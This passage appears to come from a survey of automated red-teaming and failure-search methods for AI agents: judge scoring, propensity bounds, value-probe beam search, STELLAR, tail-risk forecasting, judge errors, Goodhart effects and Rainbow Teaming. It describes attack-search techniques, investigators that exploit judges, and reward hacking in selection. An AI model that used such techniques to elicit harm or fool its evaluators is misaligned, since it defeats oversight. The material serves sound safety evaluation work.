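Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very low or very high average scores gave similar results each time, while those in the middle varied most. They saw the same pattern when they made small changes to a scenario. They attribute it to small differences in the conversation, which can push a mid-range scenario's score up or down.

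Part of the pattern follows from the scale. Five scores that average 1.2 have to be four 1s and a 2, while five that average 5 could all be 5s or could be 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10.

A search usually starts with scenarios that score 2 or 3 and keeps the changes that raise the score, so it has to pass through middling scores to reach 7. In that range, chance variation can easily look like progress. Suppose scenario A averages 5, scenario B averages 6, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, one run of each scenario will put A ahead about 36% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5% requires averaging about 22 runs of each. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a single run of each would put A ahead only about 8% of the time. Having the judge rescore the same trace won't reduce the error if the variation comes from the target.

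As with refund margins, the average can hide failures. A scenario that scores 5 every time may never fail, while one that scores 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10 has the same average but fails in two runs out of five. The elicitation rate separates the two, but it can't rank scenarios that never fail.

### When too little is also a failure

R3 can fail in only one direction, since an agent can't mislead customers too little, but other behaviors can fail in two. A refund agent that believes every claim will pay fraudsters, and one that doubts every claim will turn away people with broken lamps. Petri scores opposite failures on separate dimensions. safety-research's *Scorer*, the manual for an earlier version of Petri's judge, lists one dimension for cooperating with misuse and another for refusing harmless requests.

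Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, instead put both kinds of failure on one scale. They start from item response theory, which psychologists use to model exam results. If θ is a person's ability, b is a question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the chances change near b, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

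More ability always helps. For a propensity, such as aversion to risk, each question has an ideal band from b_l to b_u instead:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The first σ falls when the propensity is too low, and the second falls when it is too high. If r is half the width of the band, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make P equal 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its edges.

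One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. The ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1, so a model can be quite risk-seeking and still choose well, but it has less room to be cautious. With a = 1, the probability of success is 1 at a risk aversion of −1, 0.54 at 1 and 0.17 at 2.

In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' method, GPT-4.1 uses a rubric with seven anchored levels, from −3 to +3, to estimate the band for each question. They then infer the tested model's propensity, θ, from which of roughly 250 questions it answers correctly, by finding the value that makes those results most likely. The model itself never receives a rubric score.

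To test the method, the researchers instructed twelve models to lean towards one extreme or the other of a propensity. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instruction, but there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for Nemotron on introversion. The researchers also predicted whether models would succeed on benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen. Adding propensities to measures of ability improved these predictions only slightly, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiments used questions rather than tool-using agents.

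A search could turn an ideal band into a margin by treating it as an "and" in signal temporal logic, which takes the smaller of the two conditions' margins. The propensity θ has to be at least b_l and at most b_u, so the margin is the smaller of θ − b_l and b_u − θ. Suppose a judge rates from −3 to +3 how readily the refund agent trusts a claim, and the ideal band runs from −1 to +1. A trace rated 0 has a margin of +1, and a trace rated −2 or +2 has a margin of −1.

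But the band has to depend on the scenario. A customer with a photo of the broken lamp deserves more trust than one who has reported five broken lamps this month, so a fixed band would produce false failures in both cases.

### Combining several scores

An owner who wants to compare agents often needs one number for several qualities. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score agents on 300 tasks using this formula:

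score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1

Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished. The testers also injected errors such as timeouts, and robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work. This measure is unrelated to robustness in signal temporal logic. If the agent takes any action on a task's forbidden list, safety and the whole score both become 0.

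If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, an agent that completes 90% of a task and recovers from every error scores 0.92, or 0 if it also makes a forbidden payment. A plain average of the three terms would give the run with the payment 0.63, so good work would partly make up for the violation.

Multiplication works for ranking agents but produces a poor guide score, because every violation scores 0 regardless of size. While the safety term is 1, the score depends only on completion and recovery, so a search for low scores will first find conversations in which the agent does its job badly. A search for forbidden payments would work better using the dollar margin.

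One score can also be used to filter the traces that count toward another. Gupta and colleagues removed traces that the judge had rated 7 or higher for being unrealistic, for being an invalid test, or for showing that the target suspected it was being tested. This slightly raised the elicitation rate for self-preferential bias.

Claw-Eval uses 2,159 rubric items, some checked by code and others by a judge. Ye and colleagues tested whether a judge could do all the checking when given the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the checks. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that code had detected, and sometimes excused the agent's behavior. When also given the server logs, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small, but the result supports using code to decide R1 and R2 even when a judge is already reading the trace for R3.

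## How do searches use a score to find rare failures?

Once code or a judge has scored the traces, a tester can use the scores to train a model that writes better scenarios, choose which unfinished conversation to continue, or recombine the scenarios that came closest to failing. A tester can also use the highest scores to estimate how bad the worst case will be after release. The searches depend mainly on which of two traces scored higher, while the estimate also depends on how far apart the scores are.

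### Training a model to write the scenarios

The investigators that Li and colleagues trained to bring out a described behavior write a single message rather than a whole conversation. In one test, the investigator had to get the target to support a popular misconception, such as that the color red angers bulls. The training had three steps:

1. **Imitation.** The researchers ran the target on ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to work backwards from each response to its prompt.
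2. **Preference training.** The investigator wrote several prompts for the same wanted response. Training then favored the prompts that made this response more likely.
3. **Diversity.** The researchers repeated step 2 but lowered the reward for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would probably have written.

The reward in step 3 is

log p(y | x) − λ log g(x | y)

where x is the prompt, y is the wanted response, p is the target's probability of giving that response, g is the earlier investigators' probability of writing that prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on one strategy. On a test with ordinary web text, the entropy of its prompts, a measure of their variety, was 0.40 after step 2 and 1.43 for the combined investigators from all rounds.

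A rubric describes a behavior but doesn't include a specific response to work backwards from. Li and colleagues therefore trained one model to write responses that satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then searched for prompts that lead to those responses. Searching directly for prompts whose responses satisfy the rubric worked much worse.

With 25 tries per rubric, the full method succeeded on 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of a set of unusual behaviors from a psychiatric manual. Imitation alone succeeded on 82% and 76%, so the steps that used a score added only a few percentage points. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was both target and judge. These behaviors were common enough to find with little guidance, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would find a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

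### A reward that rises before the behavior appears

When a behavior is very rare, nearly all of an investigator's attempts get the same low score, so the training has nothing to reinforce.

Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, proposed a remedy in 2025 called the propensity bound. They take a response from a second model, the proposal model, which shows the behavior more readily than the target does. They then calculate how likely the target would have been to write that response itself. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the method, describes the reward as a judge's score plus a correction for this likelihood:

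S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

Here x is the scenario and y is the proposal model's response. The target writes y with probability p, and the proposal model writes it with probability q. S is the judge's score. The derivation is easiest to follow if S is the logarithm of the judge's probability that y shows the behavior. S is then 0 when that probability is 1 and negative when it is lower.

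The tester wants to know the target's propensity, which is the average of eˢ over the target's own responses:

1. This average is the sum of p(y | x) × eˢ over all possible responses.
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) gives the sum of q(y | x) × [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] × eˢ. This is an average over the proposal model's responses, so the tester can estimate it without waiting for the target to misbehave.
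3. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms in step 2 therefore gives:

log(propensity) ≥ average over q of [S + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the average reward, so it is a lower bound on the logarithm of the propensity.

For example, suppose the refund agent can mislead a customer with any of ten replies and writes each with probability 1 in 100,000, so its propensity is 1 in 10,000. If the proposal model writes each of the ten replies with probability 0.1, every sample earns a reward of 0 + log(0.00001) − log(0.1) = −9.21, which equals log(1/10,000). If a more insistent customer doubles the agent's propensity, the reward rises to −8.52. The investigator sees this change from a single sample, whereas detecting it by running the agent would take many thousands of runs.

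The bound is exact here because the proposal model writes the misleading replies in the same proportions as the target. If the proposal model always wrote the same one of the ten, the reward would be −11.5, which understates the propensity by a factor of ten. The lower bound would still be valid, but it would track only how likely the target is to write that one reply.

Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to the lab's profile on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, the investigators found previously unknown behaviors, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogs more than 1,300 behavioral patterns that automated methods brought out in open-weight models. The patterns range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

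In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that investigators learn which situations bring out a behavior, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. The lab is building realistic simulated users to help estimate that likelihood.

The method also requires the target's probability for text that another model wrote, which many commercial providers don't reveal. It would be even harder to apply to the refund agent, because the "response" would be a series of messages and tool calls, and the target might phrase every message a little differently from the proposal model. Each difference would lower the bound, even if the agent were quite likely to make the same unauthorized payment with differently worded messages.

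Importance sampling is closely related to the propensity bound, but it stops at step 2 of the derivation and so estimates the propensity itself. In the example with ten replies, each sample gives 0.00001/0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this approach to estimate the probability of a harmful output for a given query. The Alignment Research Center had tested the idea in a simpler setting in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, comparing importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Pernice and Aranguri report that importance sampling performed best.

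### Choosing which conversation to continue

Many failures appear only after several turns, so an audit also has to decide which conversations are worth continuing. In Petri, the auditor model makes this decision by reading the text. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, replace its judgment with a learned number. They describe the audit as a Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choices that adaptive stress testing uses for aircraft:

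| Part of the process | In an audit |
|---|---|
| state | the conversation so far |
| action | the auditor's next message |
| transition | the target's reply, which can vary |
| reward | the judge's score for the behavior, from 0 to 1 |

The value of a conversation is its current score plus 0.9 times its value one turn later. Suppose the refund agent accepts a customer's claim that a colleague has already checked their identity, then looks up the order, then pays the refund. If the judge scores these turns 0, 0 and 1, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A firm refusal at the first turn would also score 0, but its value would be close to 0 if the later turns also scored close to 0. Two conversations with the same score so far can therefore have different values.

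Where a conversation branches, Jao and Lampinen use either the average or the maximum of the values one turn later. They call the resulting estimators the Expected Value Probe and the Max Value Probe.

During an audit, the later scores don't exist yet, so the probe predicts the value. It takes the target's activations from one layer, averages them over the latest exchange, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted the weights to values from earlier audits, and they fitted a separate probe for each behavior and model size.

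The probe guides a beam search, which keeps several conversations going at once:

1. Start from four conversations.
2. For each one, have the auditor write two possible next messages and let the target reply to both.
3. Rank the eight results by predicted value and keep the best four.
4. Repeat for 12 turns.

This produces 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies per audit. Jao and Lampinen tested 18 behaviors from Bloom's default list on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, with ten audits for each combination. They compared the search with a Petri audit that used the same number of tokens. For each audit, they measured the peak judge score, the highest score that any part of the audit received.

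| How the audit chose conversations | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri's auditor | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Beam search with probe ranking scored 0.22 to 0.34 above Petri. Beam search that kept conversations at random scored 0.15 to 0.24 above Petri, so most of the gain came from pursuing several conversations at once. At the two larger sizes, this accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Ranking by the probes added roughly 0.06 to 0.10.

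The probes did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read each conversation and predicted how strongly the target would show the behavior in later turns. Using Opus took 288 extra judge calls per audit, while the probes use numbers that the target computes anyway. On the largest Gemma 3 model, Opus's advantage over random selection was too small to distinguish from chance.

A well-behaved target rarely scores high, so a probe has few high-scoring examples to learn from. Jao and Lampinen solved this by reusing the conversations and scores from audits of the smallest model. They fed the conversations through a larger model and trained the probe on that model's activations. On the 12B and 27B models, these probes reached peak scores within about 0.01 of those reached by probes trained on each model's own audits. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice.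 The method requires access to activations, so it suits open-weight models and companies that audit their own models.

The outcome in all these comparisons is itself a judge score. The judge is instructed to rate how strongly the target's replies "exhibit or move toward" the behavior, so a fairly high score doesn't always mean that the target failed. Using each audit's peak score also favors audits with more scored replies, because each reply is another chance for a mistakenly high score. If each of 96 harmless replies had an independent 1% chance of a wrongly high score, 62% of audits would contain at least one. This doesn't bias comparisons between the beam searches, which all produce 96 replies. It could affect the comparison with Petri, because audits that use the same number of tokens may contain different numbers of scored replies.

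A probe can also learn an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with high scores. In earlier experiments, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to separate conversations that showed a behavior from matched ones that didn't, and built the pairs in four ways. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two kinds of probe reached 0.94 on new pairs built the same way as their training pairs, but averaged only 0.51 and 0.43 on pairs built the other ways. One had apparently learned to respond to another model's writing style, and the other to the length of the text.

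To catch such shortcuts, the researchers propose checks such as testing a probe on scenarios it wasn't trained on and rescoring conversations after removing the name of the behavior. A judge that sees only the scenario, without the target's replies, should give the lowest possible score.

### Recombining the tests that scored worst

STELLAR, a search method from researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, needs only the target's answers. It keeps a population of 20 tests and recombines the features of those with low scores. For example, a request for an Italian restaurant and one for a German bar can swap cuisines. It also discards tests that are nearly identical to others. The navigation tests had 13 features and more than 11 million combinations, too many to try one by one.

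Besides the score for how well the venue matches the request, the navigation tests use a second fitness function, which rates the wording of the reply as

0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up

where follow-up means that the assistant offers a next step. Sorokin and colleagues fitted these weights to 300 ratings by ten people at BMW. The failure threshold of 0.75 applies to each function separately.

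This can make minor faults count as failures. If the three levels of each quality are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, a relevant reply that offers a next step but is very wordy scores 0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.70 and fails. A driver who gets wordy directions to the right restaurant might not call that a failure, so the number of failures partly reflects BMW's preferences about style.

The search also needs a judge whose graded scores are reliable, and a judge with reliable yes-or-no verdicts may not have them. Sorokin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from a safety dataset. They measured agreement with the dataset's labels by F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 for both verdicts and graded scores, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80 for verdicts but only 0.40 for graded scores. A tester who checked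 only verdicts would have chosen DeepSeek-V3 as the best judge, but its graded scores would have guided the search poorly.

STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with. But a search that keeps returning to its most successful tests can find the same kind of failure repeatedly. If 200 conversations all exploit one misunderstanding about store credit, the owner of the refund agent learns little from the other 199 after seeing the first.

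### Rewarding new kinds of failure

In their September 2026 follow-up, Sorokin and colleagues made diversity a separate goal. The search keeps an archive of failures and rewards each new test for its distance from the nearest archived failure, measured by comparing embeddings of the test messages. It selects tests by both fitness and distance, so an unusual test can survive even if another test has better fitness. It also regularly replaces some of its least successful tests with new ones. One version draws these at random, while the "greedy" version draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

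To measure diversity, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. They calculated it from equal-sized samples of each method's failures, so a method couldn't gain coverage just by finding more failures. The table gives the average number of failures and the coverage for three of the 18 configurations.

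| Method | Safety, GPT-4o | Navigation, GPT-5 | Car controls, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random tests | 77, 76% | 56, 88% | 40, 67% |
| original STELLAR | 216, 58% | 209, 81% | 133, 64% |
| diversity, random replacement | 96, 74% | 128, 85% | 91, 66% |
| diversity, greedy replacement | 114, 69% | 116, 88% | 76, 68% |

Rewarding diversity reduced the number of failures found, by about half in the safety tests with GPT-4o, but increased coverage. Averaged over all configurations, coverage rose from 72% for the original method to 78% for greedy replacement. Random tests also reached 78%, so a failure from the diverse search was about as likely to be of a new kind as one from random testing. But the diverse search usually finds more failures than random testing in the same time, so its full set may cover more kinds than the equal-sized samples suggest.

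On BMW's prototype for controlling car functions, however, the guided searches found significantly more failures than the unguided methods only with GPT-4o. Distance between test messages is also an imperfect measure of how failures differ, because two refund requests in quite different words can expose the same flaw and almost identical requests can fail for different reasons.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

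A failure search doesn't measure how often failures will occur after release. Anthropic instead estimates how the worst case grows with the number of scenarios. The estimate starts from the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given scenario leads to the behavior. A scenario that has never produced a failure can still have a p of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and the difference affects the forecast.

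Anthropic converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier scenario. Let s(ψ) be the share of scenarios that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

log s(ψ) = aψ + b

Anthropic fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one scenario in n should exceed:

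ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so ψ(n) rises with n. It rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 scenarios for the refund agent and obtains the first two rows of this table. The forecast uses only these two points to keep the arithmetic short.

| Scenario | Probability of failure | ψ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | measured |
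| worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | measured |
| worst in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −1.81 | forecast |
| worst in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.41 | forecast |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 scenarios once, the agent would almost certainly have passed them all. But the forecast failure rate for the riskiest of 100,000 customer conversations is about one in 60 attempts.

The forecast depends on the size of each score as well as its sign. If every pass counts as +1, the ten highest-risk scenarios all have the same score and there is no line to fit. A correct ranking is enough for a search that keeps its best scenarios, but not for the forecast. Cubing each ψ would preserve the ranking but bend the line and change the forecast. Rubric scores, which only rank behavior, are therefore a poor basis for such forecasts. Other research on rare outputs also relies on graded measurements.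 For example, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies unusual values of a readability index in stories by a small model.

Anthropic tested the forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous information. When it used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, which suggests that some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

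In another test, Anthropic varied a model's instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it has tools.

Testers can use the forecasts to decide how to spend their budget. Anthropic considered a tester who can buy either many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better choice in 63% of cases, while always choosing the model that was better more often was right in 54%. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

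Measuring the probabilities can take a lot of computation. Anthropic mostly calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword from the model's token probabilities, which is quick but misses other ways of expressing the same content. A breach of R1 has no fixed wording, so the tester would have to run each scenario many times. Anthropic suggests importance sampling as one way to reduce the computation.

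Pernice and Aranguri estimate a model's failure rate without scoring each trace. They create interpolated versions of the model in which failures are common, measure each version's failure rate with a pass-or-fail check, and extrapolate to the original model. The graded quantity is the degree of interpolation. The method can use any such check, including whether a multi-turn search finds a failure. However, the extrapolation relies on an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

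Tests of Anthropic's forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. The forecasts also assume that the test scenarios come from the same distribution as those the model will encounter after release. Scenarios from a failure search don't meet this condition, because the search selects them for their high scores. A tester who fitted the line to them would overestimate the risk to ordinary customers, so a forecast needs its own random sample.

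## What happens when the search exploits the specification instead of the agent?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring scenarios also keeps those mistakenly scored too high. It then reports false failures, which the rule's author would not count as failures. For the refund agent, a false failure can come from the judge, the wording of the rule or the scenario. Each source needs a different fix, and a better judge fixes only the first.

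### The judge, the rule or the scenario

The judge can misread the trace. For example, a simulated customer might complain that the agent said last week that the shop never refunds card payments. The agent correctly answers that a card refund is available, but the judge attributes the false statement to the agent and gives the trace an 8 on R3. A search guided by this score will produce more customers who misquote the agent, and the scores will rise even though every answer is accurate.

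*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of AI systems finding unintended solutions, describes a similar mistake in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model started adding comments that said simple code needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. ACES was supposed to fill an archive with varied puzzles, but the false labels made the archive look diverse when it wasn't. A failure search that rewards new kinds of failure could go wrong in the same way. The ACES researchers solved the problem by showing the labeling model only the code.

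The rule's wording can also cover behavior that its author would accept. Suppose a customer who trains shop staff asks the refund agent for an example of a bad reply, and the agent writes, "Sorry, we never refund cards." The R3 rubric gives a 7 or 8 when the agent "states something false about the customer's options". The example reply contains such a statement, so a judge could report the trace without misreading it.

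Some of the successes that Li and colleagues show for their investigator models seem to exploit the specification. To satisfy one rubric, the target's response had to support the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person story about being bitten, and the target continued it. In another test, meant to reveal disordered behavior in the target itself, the investigator asked the target to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who can't throw things away. Both responses arguably satisfy their rubrics, but few people would call either a flaw in the model.

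Finally, the scenario can rule out every good answer. In tools such as Petri, a model makes up the tool results, so a search can produce a policy lookup that allows card refunds and an order record that excludes them. Whatever the agent says about card refunds then contradicts one of the two. The agent could explain that its records conflict, but the search can add an instruction never to discuss internal records. The trace may then contain a real violation that no agent could have avoided, like the unavoidable crashes in tests of self-driving cars.

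*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an accidental test of this kind. Wahi spent months running automatic loops that improve an agent's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. One of 47 contract tests required the agent to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so every honest agent failed.

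### Ten failures among 100,000 traces

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false reports when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 traces contain true failures, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 true failures and about 1,000 traces with no failure.

| | True failures | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| number of traces | 10 | 99,990 |
| share the judge flags | 90% | 1% |
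| reported failures | 9 | about 1,000 |

The judge flags about 1,009 traces as failures, of which 9 are real. A random sample of 100 flagged traces would contain about one real failure on average. Catching the tenth real failure would barely change this. For half of the flagged traces to be real failures, the judge could wrongly flag only 9 of the 99,990 harmless traces, or about 1 in 11,000.

A guided search changes these numbers because it doesn't draw scenarios at random. Suppose it makes real failures 100 times as common, so that 100,000 traces contain 1,000 of them. The same judge would flag 900 real failures and 990 harmless traces. But if the search also finds the kinds of scenario that confuse the judge, the share of harmless traces flagged could rise from 1% to 10%. The judge would then flag 9,900 harmless traces, and only about 8% of all flagged traces would be real failures.

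### Why the top score is usually too high

A search typically reports the traces with the highest scores, and these are also the traces that the judge is most likely to have overrated. A simple model shows by how much:

score = true severity + judge error

Suppose a trace's score is its severity plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trace scores 4, its expected severity is 2, because severity and error have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. The same reasoning applies to the top score, so half of its excess over the average is expected to be error.

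The two variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The highest-scoring of 1,000 traces scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, and has a true severity of about 2.3. The most severe trace has a severity of about 3.2, but the search usually picks a different one.

A more accurate judge reduces the loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that selecting for a high score raises true value and noise in proportion to their variances. If the standard deviation of the judge's error is half that of severity, its variance is a quarter as large, so one fifth of the top score's excess over the average is expected to be error.

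In this model, searching more traces always helps, even though the top score increasingly overstates the severity. That can change if the judge occasionally makes a much larger mistake. Suppose the judge confuses who said what in 1 trace in 1,000, which adds 10 to the score on top of the usual error. The table gives the expected true severity of the top-scoring trace.

| Traces searched | Usual error only | With rare misreadings |
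|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A search of 100 traces will probably not encounter a misreading, but a search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of encountering at least one. A misread trace nearly always gets the top score, whether or not the agent did anything wrong, so the larger search returns a less severe trace on average.

A tester who runs enough scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure has the same chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 mistake by the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a related point about best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it finds a rare exploit depends on n and on how often the exploit occurs.

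### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly larger errors become rarer.

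In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two quantities is very large and one of them has a much heavier tail, that one probably accounts for nearly all of the sum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to a score that is the sum of an output's true value and an error. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of outputs scoring above a cutoff falls back to that of a randomly picked output as the cutoff rises indefinitely. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

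In the example with rare misreadings, every misreading adds the same 10 points, so the errors only resemble a heavy tail. With 100,000 traces, the search can again favor the more severe traces among those misread, and the expected severity recovers to 1.8. With a true heavy tail, a longer search keeps finding larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors were too. A judge's scores on a scale from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the formal sense because the scale has a maximum, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded scores as a way to prevent the extreme outcome.

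But a bounded scale makes it harder to assume that errors are independent of severity. A trace that deserves a 9 can be overrated by only one point, while one that deserves a 1 can be overrated by nine. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is small, and optimizing the measure drives the true value to zero. The true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail alone doesn't protect a search.

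In the standard experiment on this problem, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used one reward model in place of human raters and optimized a language model against an imperfect copy of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the true reward first rose as the language model moved away from its starting point and then declined. Independent noise of the kind in the first example would only have slowed the rise, so something else must have caused the decline.

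The decline doesn't require training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the same pattern for methods that only select among outputs. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found in a robot control experiment that choosing among more candidate actions increasingly favored those with over-optimistic scores. Choosing randomly, with high-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly. A failure search uses the same kind of selection, but to find bad outputs instead of good ones.

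### The Rainbow Teaming search

The best-known case from a failure search is Rainbow Teaming, which looked for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It kept an archive of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten styles, such as slang or role play. The search repeatedly altered archived prompts and replaced a cell's prompt when a new one did better.

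In the first version, "better" meant that a safety classifier gave the answer a higher probability of being unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced text so unlike normal writing that it confused both the target and the classifier. The classifier began to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

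The researchers replaced the score with a comparison, in which a judge model read the answers to the old and new prompts and chose the more harmful one. They also had the judge compare the answers in the opposite order, to reduce any preference for the one it read first. Samvelyan says this version was more resilient.

An experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) supports this account. The researchers ran the search against Llama 2-chat 7B, once with scores from the classifier Llama Guard and once with comparisons. The score-based search had a higher success rate according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4, which had not guided either search. The score-based search also soon stopped updating its archive, because Llama Guard's score can't exceed 1.0 and many prompts had reached that limit. The comparison-based search continued to replace prompts even after every cell in its archive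 held a successful one.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives this ceiling as one reason to prefer comparisons. The other is that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. But the judge chooses between two answers even when both are safe, so a win doesn't mean the target failed. The experiment also used GPT-4 instead of people as the independent check. In a separate sample of 100 prompts and answers, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. However, unusual text could mislead GPT-4 too.

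Li and colleagues had a related problem when they trained investigators to get harmful answers. The basic reward was the probability that the target would begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Because a target can agree and then write something harmless, they added a judge to check the whole answer. The judge's instructions include an example of a reply that promises a bomb but gives a cake recipe. They report that some investigators still exploited their judges and leave a systematic study to future work.

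### What human readers found

The strongest evidence about how often this happens comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Its researchers used five methods to get harmful answers from four open-weight models. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. This share depends on the mix of methods and models in the sample, so it isn't a general accuracy rate for judges.

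One method makes small random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected each method's rate for false flags. Its many attempts had given the judge many chances to make a mistake. For methods that improve a prompt step by step, later steps did not consistently produce answers that people rated as more harmful.

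Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample from this set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. They might do better on ordinary conversations, because the first judge had already removed the clear refusals, which are easy to recognize. But a failure search reports the traces that a judge flags, so low accuracy on them is a serious problem. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

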